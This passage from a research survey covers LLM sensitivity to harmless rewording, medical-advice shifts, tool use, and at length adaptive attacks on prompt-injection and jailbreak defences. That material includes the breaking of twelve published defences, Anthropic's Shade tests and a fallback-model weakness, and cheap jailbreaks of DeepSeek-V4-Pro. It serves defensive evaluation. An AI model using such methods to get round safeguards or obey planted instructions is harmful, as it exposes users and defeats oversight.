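An unusual split into tokens can change an answer even without a typo. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) left the text unchanged but divided it into different tokens from the same vocabulary. A 7-billion-parameter model still understood most prompts, but it failed some problems it would normally solve and solved others it would normally fail. Ordinary users can't cause this, since the tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way. During training, the difference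 that an unusual split made inside most of the model's layers became much smaller but didn't disappear.

### Whether reasoning absorbs the change

Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning made models more resistant to several attacks. The results for harmless changes conflict. The table compares losses in percentage points.

| Model and change | Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
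|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, typos, extra spaces and missing words | Average accuracy | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4.1, made-up words before the question | Average drop in the worst tenth (MMLU-Pro) | 19.7 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4, slips to a neighbouring key | Average accuracy | 9.3 | 14.7 |

The figures for Claude come from Romanou and colleagues, who asked it to write out a chain of thought. A separate judge found that the altered prompts also lowered the quality of the written reasoning, which may be why writing it out helped so little. Zhang and colleagues saw a much larger benefit for GPT-4.1. They also found that even a low level of reasoning made GPT-5.4 far more stable, but going from medium to high did not further reduce the drop in the worst tenth. At the high level, GPT-5.4 rarely made new calculation errors but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

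The third row contradicts the other two and is the least reliable. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only 100 questions from each of four tests, so the difference between 9.3 and 14.7 points amounts to about 22 questions. They also report that typos in numbers caused most of the failures in mathematics. If a typo turns 15 into 16, the correct answer changes, and a model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong. The model cannot recover the original number if it appears nowhere else. Romanou and colleagues kept typos out of mathematical expressions for this reason.

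Irrelevant sentences can still mislead reasoning models. *DAGGER* (2026) adds distracting sentences to Bengali mathematics problems. Models specialised in reasoning lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points, while the worst-affected ordinary model lost 40.7. The most harmful sentences gave quantities for a person or thing related to the one in the question. The reasoning models also used about five times as many tokens. The best of them was the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, so these results may not generalise to the largest models.

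Reasoning therefore seems to reduce sensitivity in most cases, though how much depends on the change. It can't help much when the change removes information or leads the model to misunderstand the question.

### Typos and tone in patients' messages

In medicine, a few changed answers can matter a great deal. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts, then asked language models what the patients should do. The changes included typos, extra white space, missing gender markers, and uncertain, dramatic or informal language, according to Zewe in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*.

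Medical Economics reports in *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* that the models became 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home instead of seeking care. Unlike the flips in Zhang and colleagues' study, these errors leaned in the more dangerous direction, since a patient who wrongly stays at home may miss treatment. Slang and dramatic expressions had the greatest effect, according to *Typos, Slang Trip Up AI Medical Assessments* (2025). The models also made about 7% more errors for female patients, and recommended self-management to women more often even after the researchers removed all gender cues.

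People who write nervously or make many typos could therefore get worse advice than others with the same symptoms. An average over all patients would partly hide this difference.

It is less clear that all these changes left the right advice unchanged, because a doctor might reasonably draw some conclusion from how anxious or uncertain a patient sounds. But the follow-up research mentioned in *Typos, Slang Trip Up AI Medical Assessments* found that the same changes did not affect the accuracy of human doctors. That work was still under review in June 2025, and the language models in the original study are now at least a year and a half old.

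### A measurement that could settle the question

None of these tests includes GPT-6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. The newest models tested are GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Zhang and colleagues mostly ran without reasoning. The best current models, reasoning at full length, may therefore have almost stopped making such mistakes. Or their average scores may be steady while individual answers still change when the wording does.

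To tell whether a change in wording makes a model fail, researchers would have to run each question many times in its original and reworded forms. If a model gets a question right half the time, its scores on the two versions will typically differ by about 16 percentage points through chance alone when each is run 20 times. With 200 runs of each, the typical difference falls to 5 points. Testing 500 questions this way would take 200,000 answers per model, which is expensive at full reasoning, but a large laboratory could afford it.

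The analysis should report flips and changes on individual questions alongside average accuracy. Picking out the questions with the largest drops exaggerates the effect, because some of those drops are due to chance. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues used half of the runs to choose the worst questions and the other half to measure the drop. GPT-5.5 still lost 12.0 points on its worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions and GPT-5.4 lost 29.0, so chance does not explain the effect.

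Testing people on the same altered questions is necessary to tell whether a four-point loss with typos in half the words is a defect of language models or a normal consequence of hard-to-read text. Each person should see only one version of a question, so that memory doesn't affect the result. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) allows a similar comparison in medicine. It contains decisions by people and language models on the same altered cases, including whether a patient can manage at home or should see a clinician.

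If the newest models changed their answers after a harmless rewording no more often than when the original question was simply repeated, it would be hard to argue that sensitivity to such changes is built in. If they changed their answers clearly more often than people did, and at least as often as earlier models did, training and reasoning would have failed to solve the easiest version of the problem, in which nobody is trying to make the model fail.

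## Do defences hold against attackers who adapt?

A model that handles harmless rewording may still fail against an attacker who studies its defences and looks for what they miss. Researchers who think the weakness is built in expect attackers to get past each new defence. Those who trust training and longer reasoning expect attackers to fail more and more often. A low attack success rate supports the second view only if the attackers had a real chance to adapt to the defence.

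### Why a fixed list of attacks can give a perfect score

Developers often test a defence with a static set of attacks, usually prompts that worked on an earlier model. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a planted instruction, and a public list contains 50 of them. A developer trains a filter on the list, and the filter learns to block all 50, along with 900 of the other 950.

The attack success rate is 0% on the list and 5% for an attacker who picks one of the 1,000 wordings at random. An attacker who keeps trying will need about 20 attempts on average to find a wording that gets through. They can then send that wording to everyone the filter protects, with a success rate close to 100%.

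In symbols, let s(a, d) be the probability that attack a succeeds against defence d. A static test measures

the average of s(a, d) over all a in a fixed list,

while an adaptive attacker is looking for

the maximum of s(a, d) over all a that the attacker can find with budget B.

Even a good adaptive test gives only a lower bound on the highest success rate an attacker could reach. The average success rate on a fixed list of attacks can be zero however high that maximum is, especially if the developer used the same list, or a similar one, to build the defence.

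A high score against a known attack can still be useful. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that in July 2026 Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 that blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That technique had prompted US export controls, so Anthropic had good reason to block it. But the 99% figure applies only to that technique, not to new ones attackers may try.

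Recent models resist fixed attacks much better than adaptive ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 using four families of automated jailbreak and 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. All three models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises for a request almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that revised their prompts during the attempt.

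### Four kinds of defence

The easiest defence is to add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model doesn't lose track of it. RPO searches automatically for wording that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

Developers can also train the model further on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign do it for prompt injection.

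A filter leaves the model unchanged and adds a separate detector, usually a small classifier, that reads the model's input or output and blocks anything suspicious. A company can add a filter to any model, but it has to decide how strict to make it. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 emails, ten of which contain planted instructions. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary emails will raise about 109 alarms, of which only about one in 12 will be genuine. Making the filter strict enough to catch the tenth attack could block a lot more ordinary mail.

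Hidden checks rely on something the attacker presumably doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text probably contains instructions that distracted it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different, harmless request. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, those calls probably came from the material it read and not from the user.

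Unlike CaMeL's fixed plans and permissions, all four kinds work only if a neural network reacts correctly to text that the attacker wrote.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences of these kinds. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. For each defence, they chose the attack method they thought most likely to work and adapted it to that defence. The four methods available were gradient-guided search, reinforcement learning (training an attacking model by rewarding its successes), a search that repeatedly varies its best attempts, and human attackers. They checked the successes by hand so that errors in automatic scoring couldn't inflate the results.

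| Kind of defence | Defence | Aim of the attack | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instructions | Spotlighting | Injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | Injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt instructions | RPO | Jailbreak | 96% to 98% |
| Further training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreak | 100% |
| Further training | StruQ | Injection | 100% |
| Further training | MetaSecAlign | Injection | 96% |
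| Filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Injection | Above 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Injection | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Injection | Above 80% |
| Hidden check | MELON | Injection | 76% to 95% |

Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. On the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, for example, the rate was 2% for MetaSecAlign and as low as 1% for the two prompt-based defences against injection. The figures in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the team largely followed each defence's own test procedure. The figure for Data Sentinel also measures something different from the others. It is the model's accuracy in performing the attacker's task instead of the user's, which was about the same as with no defence.

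The paper confirmed an earlier finding. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (April 2025), Zhan, Fang and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past all eight agent defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50%.

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition in which more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. These counts are hard to compare without the number of attempts. Success rates on a selected set of scenarios and defences are more useful. The static attack never succeeded, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the participants as a group succeeded in all of them, though a single success by any of the hundreds of participants was enough. People may since have lost their advantage over machines, as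 OpenAI's GPT-Red did far better than human attackers in 2026.

### How far the twelve results reach

The attackers in this study had advantages that many real attackers lack. Nasr and colleagues gave them a large amount of computing power because they wanted to test whether each defence worked at all, not how hard it was to break. In attacks on filters, the attackers also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real service might not reveal.

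They are this generous to attackers because they follow cryptography, where people judge a system on the assumption that the attacker knows its design. A defence should still work against someone who has read the paper describing it. They accept a defence as secure if breaking it takes an impossible amount of computing, but not if it only takes a day on a cluster of processors.

MELON would have been a poor defence even if it had stayed secret, though secrecy helped somewhat. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the paper and the code.

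Nasr and colleagues compare the three trained defences to early work on image classifiers, in which training against fixed or weak attacks quickly failed against stronger ones. They note that image classifiers did gain meaningful robustness when training kept searching for new attacks as the model learned, but only against the type of attack used in the search. GPT-Red's contest with its defenders is closer to this kind of training, so the failure of StruQ or Circuit Breakers doesn't show that OpenAI's adversarial training fails too.

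The study also did not test any system that, like CaMeL, enforces a fixed plan in ordinary software. Its results are strong evidence against relying on a prompt, a filter or a hidden check alone, and they give agent developers a reason to prefer limits that don't depend on a model's judgment.

Nasr and colleagues got their attacks through even when several filters worked together. They still consider filters useful, because filters are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

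### Revising an attack or just repeating it

An adaptive attacker learns from its failures but also makes more attempts, so it is easy to credit learning for successes that repetition alone would have produced.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker can see the defender's earlier replies and change its approach, while the defender treats each round as a new conversation. Attacks succeed in the first round in 0% to 1% of runs, and within 15 rounds in 8.3% to 19.0%.

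This is a large rise, and testing only the first round would have made these models look almost immune. But repeated tries could produce a similar rise without any learning. An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 15 independent tries about 14% of the time, which is in the middle of the range the benchmark found. To measure the value of revising an attack, researchers would need a comparison group of attackers who get 15 fresh attempts and never see a reply.

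The benchmark gives clearer evidence that results from a single attacker, or a single average, can mislead. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best of them did alone. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, at 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. These two figures come from few runs, but their 95% ranges (36% to 80% and 1% to 30%) don't overlap. If an attacker can choose the scenario, the 60% matters more than the 8.3% average. The order of the models also changed a lot from scenario to scenario.

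### Anthropic's results for recent models

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed results of this kind. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) warns that fixed lists of attacks can give a false sense of security, citing Nasr and colleagues. It reports tests with both fixed and adaptive attacks. The security company Gray Swan ran most of these tests.

The fixed test uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. The adaptive tests for coding agents use Shade, an automated attacker that improves through search and reinforcement learning, with some human help. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against older Claude models, then runs it against newer Claude models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario. The card also introduces a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer on more varied attacks.

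The figures below are for models that reason before they act. "Probes" are extra safeguards that check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

| Model | Fixed attacks, one try | Fixed attacks, 15 tries | Earlier Shade, per attempt | Stronger Shade, per attempt | Stronger Shade with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
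| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | – | – | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Even an adaptive test can overstate a model's robustness if the attacker is too weak. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Three months later, the stronger version of the Shade attacker succeeded in 87% of its attempts on Fable 5. Sonnet 5 had looked almost immune to the earlier version of Shade, but the stronger one succeeded against it about 65 times as often.

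The results for Fable 5.1 partly measure an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a safety classifier flags a request as possible hacking. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the stronger Shade test, and every successful attack was on the older model. The overall success rate of 56.87% therefore implies that roughly 89% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.8 worked. In the fixed test, which uses 1,804 attacks that once worked widely, only one of the 1,653 runs that went to a fallback model ended in a successful attack. A model can therefore resist nearly all the attacks on a fixed list and still fail almost every time against an attacker who has practised.

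None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is robust. The classifier selected those requests, so they may have been the less dangerous ones. Shade was also trained against older models, and an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might do better. Fable 5.1's own robustness makes little difference to users, since they get whichever model the classifier selects. A safeguard against misuse for hacking made these agents easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

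Results outside coding were much better. Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 agents that operate a computer through its screen, although it had practised on the same 14 scenarios. In 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with Anthropic's strongest set. But the browser attacks came from tests on an older model, Opus 4.7, so that test was closer to a fixed list of attacks than to an attacker who adapts. Gray Swan's stronger attacker was for coding, and computer-use agents might not hold up as well against a similarly improved attacker.

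Anthropic calls the coding test highly permissive. Real attackers usually can't practise on the exact task they will attack, and hundreds of failed attempts might expose them. These are fair reasons not to treat 56.87% as the risk of an ordinary coding session, but they don't explain the difference between the two versions of Shade, which had the same scenarios and the same number of attempts.

Anthropic has since replaced this model. The successor came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A newer or more capable model is not necessarily safer. In the table, Sonnet 5 resisted both versions of Shade much better than the larger models did when they ran without probes.

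### Two readings of the same evidence

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the September results in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, put them under the heading "Prompt Injection Is Approaching Solved". He thinks users can in practice assume that nobody will hijack their agents, at least for now. But he adds that attackers learn, so the results might not hold up against them, and that at a failure rate of 0.1%, anyone who faces a thousand attempts should expect about one to succeed. He also suggests letting users switch off the fallback to a weaker model, so that a suspicious request fails instead.

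In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security non-profit, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). This conflicts less with Mowshowitz's judgment than it seems to, because Mowshowitz is mainly describing how often things go wrong for an ordinary user, while Fogel is describing a design that still offers no guarantee. The September figures support Mowshowitz for computer use but not for coding, where an attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios even with probes running.

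### A model that fails cheaply

Attackers can get past the safeguards of some widely used models without much effort. In *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. When the team directly made harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, the model refused all of them. With three simple jailbreaks, the attack success rate was between 98% and 100% in each area.

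| Jailbreak | Average success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Already public, written for the previous model | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| New, first method | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
| New, second method | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

The public jailbreak needed only ordinary user access. The other two needed some of the extra controls that DeepSeek gives developers. None of the three made the model noticeably less capable, so it gave the attacker detailed answers once it stopped refusing.

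The direct requests, which the model refused 100% of the time, are an even weaker test than a fixed list of attacks, because they include no attacks. The public jailbreak had circulated on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 and worked unchanged on the new model, so a static test using old attacks would have been enough to expose the problem. Static tests can show that a model is not robust, although a model that passes may still be vulnerable.

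The findings concern the safeguards built into the model. A company could add filters in its own service, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them, and DeepSeek can't fix copies that people already have.

### What a higher cost buys

An imperfect defence can still be useful. Locks and alarms don't stop every burglar, but they make most burglaries not worth the trouble. Similarly, a defence that increases the time needed for an attack from 15 minutes to several weeks helps, even if a skilled team can still break it. Nasr and colleagues' study deliberately ignored how much effort attacks required, so its results can't distinguish a defence that takes 15 minutes to break from one that takes several weeks.

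In July 2026, FAR.AI began publishing estimates of how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers four leading models, whose estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold. The team jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol it found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests, below an estimated $14,000.

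Longer tests by outsiders had similar results. According to Mowshowitz's review, one company spent 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to help with hacking. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Another company sent 6,700 prompts and also failed. By contrast, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's defences failed in 15 minutes.

Whether a higher cost deters anyone depends on how many times the attacker can use the result. Suppose finding an attack costs C, it then works on a share q of N targets, and each success is worth v. The attacker makes a profit if

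N × q × v > C.

With q at 50% and v at $100, an attack that costs $140 covers its cost after three targets, and one that costs $14,000 does so after 280. The higher cost would deter someone who wants to hijack one particular agent, but not someone who can send the same email to 10,000 inboxes. But if the developer blocks the $14,000 attack after 100 targets, the attacker has earned only about $5,000, a net loss of about $9,000.

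Making attacks harder is therefore most useful when the developer can also detect them and respond quickly, so that attackers have to find new ones. This favours models that run on the developer's own computers. It doesn't protect downloaded models, because a single public jailbreak works on a copy for as long as anyone uses it.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker wants money. A group seeking help with a biological weapon might need to succeed only once, and a cost of $14,000 would not stop a well-funded group. Making attacks expensive is a sensible way to protect a shop's customer service agent, but it is not enough to prevent the worst kinds of misuse.

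Against the stronger Shade, Anthropic's probes cut the success rate of attempts on Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%, which is a real benefit if the attacker gets one try. But the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36 of 40, so the probes gave little protection against an attacker with 200 tries.

Safeguards also inconvenience ordinary users. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers still block some harmless requests. Judging a defence fairly means weighing such problems against the extra work the defence creates for attackers.

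### What a convincing test would need

A single attack success rate can't settle this disagreement, because testers can get almost any rate by choosing a suitable attacker. A curve showing how the success rate rises as the attacker spends more would be better, because it could distinguish a defence that breaks after $100 from one that breaks after $1 million. This would require testers to disclose the number of attempts, the hours of skilled work, the computing power and what the attackers knew about the defence.

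The attackers should come from outside the company and have had no part in training the model. There should be several, since the three attacking models in *Adaptive Adversaries* found far more together than any one did alone. They should know how the defence works and be able to practise on the complete system, including any fallback model. They should then attack scenarios that neither they nor the developer have used before, which would answer Anthropic's objection that Shade practises on the test itself.

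When attackers can try repeatedly, testers should report the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios with at least one success, for one try, ten tries and several hundred. Some attackers should get the same number of tries without seeing the replies, to show how much the others gain from seeing them. People should check the attacks counted as successes. Testers should also give the agent ordinary tasks under the same safeguards, so that a system can't score well by refusing to work.

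Testers should also limit their conclusions to attackers with budgets similar to those tested. If 300 independent attackers each spend $14,000 and all fail, the success rate for attackers of that kind is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence. Such a test would cost $4.2 million, a modest sum for a leading AI company, but it would provide little evidence about an attacker with $1 million to spend.

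Repeating the test on each new generation of models would show whether defences are improving. If newly recruited attackers needed about ten times as much effort with each generation to reach the same success rate, without a matching loss of usefulness in the models, training would be working in practice, even if no model ever became unbreakable. If the effort required rose at first but fell back to its old level after attackers had practised for a few weeks, the low success rates would have been due to attackers' unfamiliarity with the defence.

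## Do tools help when the question is altered?

Attackers with hundreds of attempts put an agent under unusual pressure. A milder test has no attacker and changes only the question, while the tool works properly. If tools make agents more resilient, meaning better at keeping the right answer, they are most likely to do so in this test.

### Higher accuracy or a smaller drop

A tool can raise a model's accuracy without making it more resilient. To tell the two apart, researchers need four scores: accuracy on the original and the altered questions, each with and without the tool. They can then compare

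relative drop = 1 − (accuracy on altered questions ÷ accuracy on original questions)

with and without the tool.

If a model misreads a question with probability t and, when it reads the question correctly, miscalculates with probability c, its accuracy is (1 − t)(1 − c). A code interpreter brings c close to zero but does not change t. The figures below are invented.

| Questions | t | c | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code |
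|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 20% | 72% | 90% |
| With larger numbers | 10% | 50% | 45% | 90% |
| With an irrelevant clause | 30% | 20% | 56% | 70% |

Larger numbers lower the model's score by 27 percentage points when it works without code, but don't change its score when it uses code. The irrelevant clause lowers the score by 22% in relative terms in both cases. This is a drop of 20 percentage points with code and 16 without, because the model started from a higher score with code. The model still scores higher with code on all three sets of questions.

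In the example of the shop that has 7 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 5 pens, suppose we add that two of the boxes are scratched. The answer is still 79. A model that wrongly removes the scratched boxes writes a program for (7 − 2) × 12 − 5, and the interpreter returns 55. The program runs without an error, so the agent gets no warning and may confidently report 55. A model that reasons in words can make the same mistake, but it may correct itself partway through, since scratches don't change the number of pens. If models misread questions more often when they translate them into code, t is higher with the tool, and the tool could make them less resilient.

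### New numbers in science problems

*SciDA* (Zhou, Miao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for tools. The team collected about 1,000 competition-level problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Each problem comes with a short program that computes the correct answer for any permitted set of numbers. The team tested models once on the original numbers and five times on random ones. They ran one model, a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without a code interpreter.

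| Problems | With code: original → random | Relative drop | Without code: original → random | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55.68% → 42.05% | 24% | 53.19% → 32.08% | 40% |
| Medium | 48.68% → 38.04% | 22% | 46.30% → 24.66% | 47% |
| Hard | 42.54% → 32.63% | 23% | 34.65% → 22.89% | 34% |
| All | 49.84% → 38.26% | 23% | 46.12% → 27.01% | 41% |

With code, Gemini was more accurate and had a smaller relative drop in accuracy at every level of difficulty. On the hard problems, the benefit was mostly higher accuracy. Gemini lost 9.9 points with code and 11.8 without, a difference of about four problems out of the 228 that the percentages imply. Across all the problems, it lost 11.6 points with code and 19.1 without, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

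Even with code, the drop was nearly a quarter. Many of the problems come from published competitions and textbooks, so a model may remember some of the original answers, and an interpreter can't replace that memory when the numbers change. The team also read a sample of wrong answers by two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o. In every subject except biology, at least two-thirds of the errors were in calculation. This suggests an interpreter could help a lot, although the calculation errors included confused units and answers with the wrong precision, which an interpreter doesn't automatically prevent.

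### When the tool is sensitive to wording too

A second comparison is much less favourable to tools. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025) expands 100 university-level problems, such as integrals and limits, into a benchmark of 35,368 by adding symbols or numbers to the formulas, or by inserting complicated expressions that equal 1 and so leave the answer unchanged. It tests five models on the problems with Python, and then without it.

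| Model | With code: original → whole benchmark | Relative drop | Without code: original → whole benchmark | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% → 35.3% | 54% | 40% → 16.8% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% → 46.2% | 44% | 79% → 48.9% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% → 58.1% | 36% | 87% → 54.9% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% → 69.5% | 20% | 95% → 78.5% | 17% |
| o4-mini | 92% → 76.1% | 17% | 95% → 78.1% | 18% |

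Code doubled GPT-4o's accuracy on the whole benchmark but barely changed its relative drop in accuracy. Shalyt and colleagues call GPT-4o substantially more robust with code, which is true of one large group of problems, where random two- and three-digit numbers replaced all the added symbols. The relative drop there was 22% with code and 46% without. But when the added symbols stayed, the drop was 25% with code and 14% without. The two strongest models in the table, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored lower with code on both the original problems and the whole benchmark.

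Part of the reason is that SymPy, the usual Python package for such problems, is itself sensitive to how a formula is written, even though it doesn't make random mistakes. Used alone, it solved all 100 original problems, which the team had checked with software of this kind when choosing them, but only 39.2% of the whole benchmark and 21.9% of the problems with inserted expressions equal to 1. It could not recognise two of the five hardest types of expression as equal to 1, although some language models solved many problems that contained them.

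An agent may gain more from a tool if it first rewrites the question in a form the tool can handle. The evidence is a single altered integral that GPT-4o and standard mathematical software each failed to solve alone. The combination solved it when the researchers told GPT-4o to simplify the integral before passing it to the software.

### Irrelevant information

If an interpreter prevents calculation mistakes but not misreadings, it should help more with altered numbers than with irrelevant facts. Li, Cui and colleagues (2024) found some early support for this in *GSM-Plus*. They made eight variations of each of 1,319 school mathematics problems, including new numbers, rewordings and added facts that don't affect the answer. People did about equally well on the originals (96.8%) and the variations (98.8%), so the changes did not make the problems much harder for a careful reader.

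Among models with 13 billion parameters, the performance of one that wrote programs fell by 11.8% in relative terms after numerical changes, and that of one that reasoned in words fell by 14.0%. On problems with irrelevant information, the relative drops were 40.6% and 43.9% for two models that wrote programs, and 31.8% and 39.4% for two that reasoned in words. These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were also trained differently, so the use of code may not have caused the differences.

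A more accurate model can still lose a larger share of its accuracy when problems are altered. Meta built CodeLlama by training Llama 2 further on computer code. The 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, which wrote programs, fell from 35.9% to 21.7%, a relative drop of 40%. Llama 2, which reasoned in words, fell from 25.4% to 16.6%, a relative drop of 35%. Li and colleagues also tried four ways of prompting the same models on a smaller sample. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2, asking for a program worked worst on the altered problems.

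*DAGGER* has a more direct comparison for irrelevant facts, which it adds to Bengali mathematics problems. On two sets of these altered problems, GPT-4.1 scored 64.9% and 63.2% when it reasoned in words, but 56.0% and 49.6% when it wrote programs. About 95% of the programs ran successfully, so most of the wrong answers came from programs that computed the wrong thing. *DAGGER* gives no score for GPT-4.1's programs on the unaltered problems, so these results don't show whether the added facts reduced accuracy more with programs than with reasoning in words.

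The same work also tested a remedy in which the model writes a diagram of the calculation instead of an ordinary program. The model marks each quantity in the diagram as relevant or irrelevant, and software then runs the diagram to compute the answer from the relevant quantities only. In the pens problem, the model would have to list the two scratched boxes and decide whether they matter. GPT-4.1 scored 69.2% and 65.2% with this method, higher than when it reasoned in words or wrote ordinary programs.

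To test whether the marks themselves helped, the researchers trained two smaller models to write the diagrams with and without them. The marks made almost no difference on unaltered problems. When the problems included irrelevant facts, the marks raised accuracy from 39.5% to 42.4% for the smaller of the two models and from 60.4% to 65.4% for the larger. These gains are modest, but they fit the theory's prediction that the marks help models read the question.

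### Three methods on the same problems

Kutakh tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of school problems, in which the second problem had new names and numbers. The model attempted the same pairs with each of three methods: reasoning in words (chain of thought), writing a single program, and writing code one step at a time, seeing each result before continuing.

| Method | Original problems | Altered problems | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
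|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Stepwise code | 96.4% | 95.0% | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Kutakh had expected the single program to be the most resilient method, but it produced the most flips in both directions. The difference between the methods was not statistically significant (p = .096), so the results show no advantage for code but don't prove a disadvantage. The test also treated the three sets of results as independent, although they came from the same problems.

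Much of the difference may come from a single problem, which appears 11 times in the sample with different details. Both code methods failed on nine of the altered versions and chain of thought on two, though all three had solved the original almost every time. Without this problem, the number of answers that went from right to wrong would be about 22 for the single program and 16 for each of the other methods. The problem is also ambiguous. A man buys 60 cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", where the number of cannolis could be the 60 he has just bought or the 100 he now owns.

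A model may not correct a misreading even when it sees intermediate results. In another problem, the correct answer is three hours, the time a man spends each week writing to his pen pals. With stepwise code, the model answered six hours on all eight copies of the original, apparently because it counted the letters he receives as well as those he writes. Every step ran correctly, so the results didn't expose the mistake. The model was wrong on only three of the eight altered versions, so this misreading probably accounts for five of the 11 answers that went from wrong to right.

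Code had little chance to help in this experiment. Haiku already solved nearly 98% of the original problems in words, which left few calculation mistakes for an interpreter to prevent. Program-aided models showed a large benefit on GSM-Hard in 2022, but with a much weaker model and much larger numbers. Kutakh also notes that the problems were public before Haiku's training ended, so the model may have remembered some solutions, which would probably help chain of thought most.

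### Which errors remain

Research on harder, unaltered problems also suggests that code changes the kind of mistakes models make. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems chosen because Python would help but not be enough to solve them. Average accuracy rose from 37.6% to 43.3% when the models could run code. OpenAI's o4-mini gained the most, from 45.1% to 64.4%.

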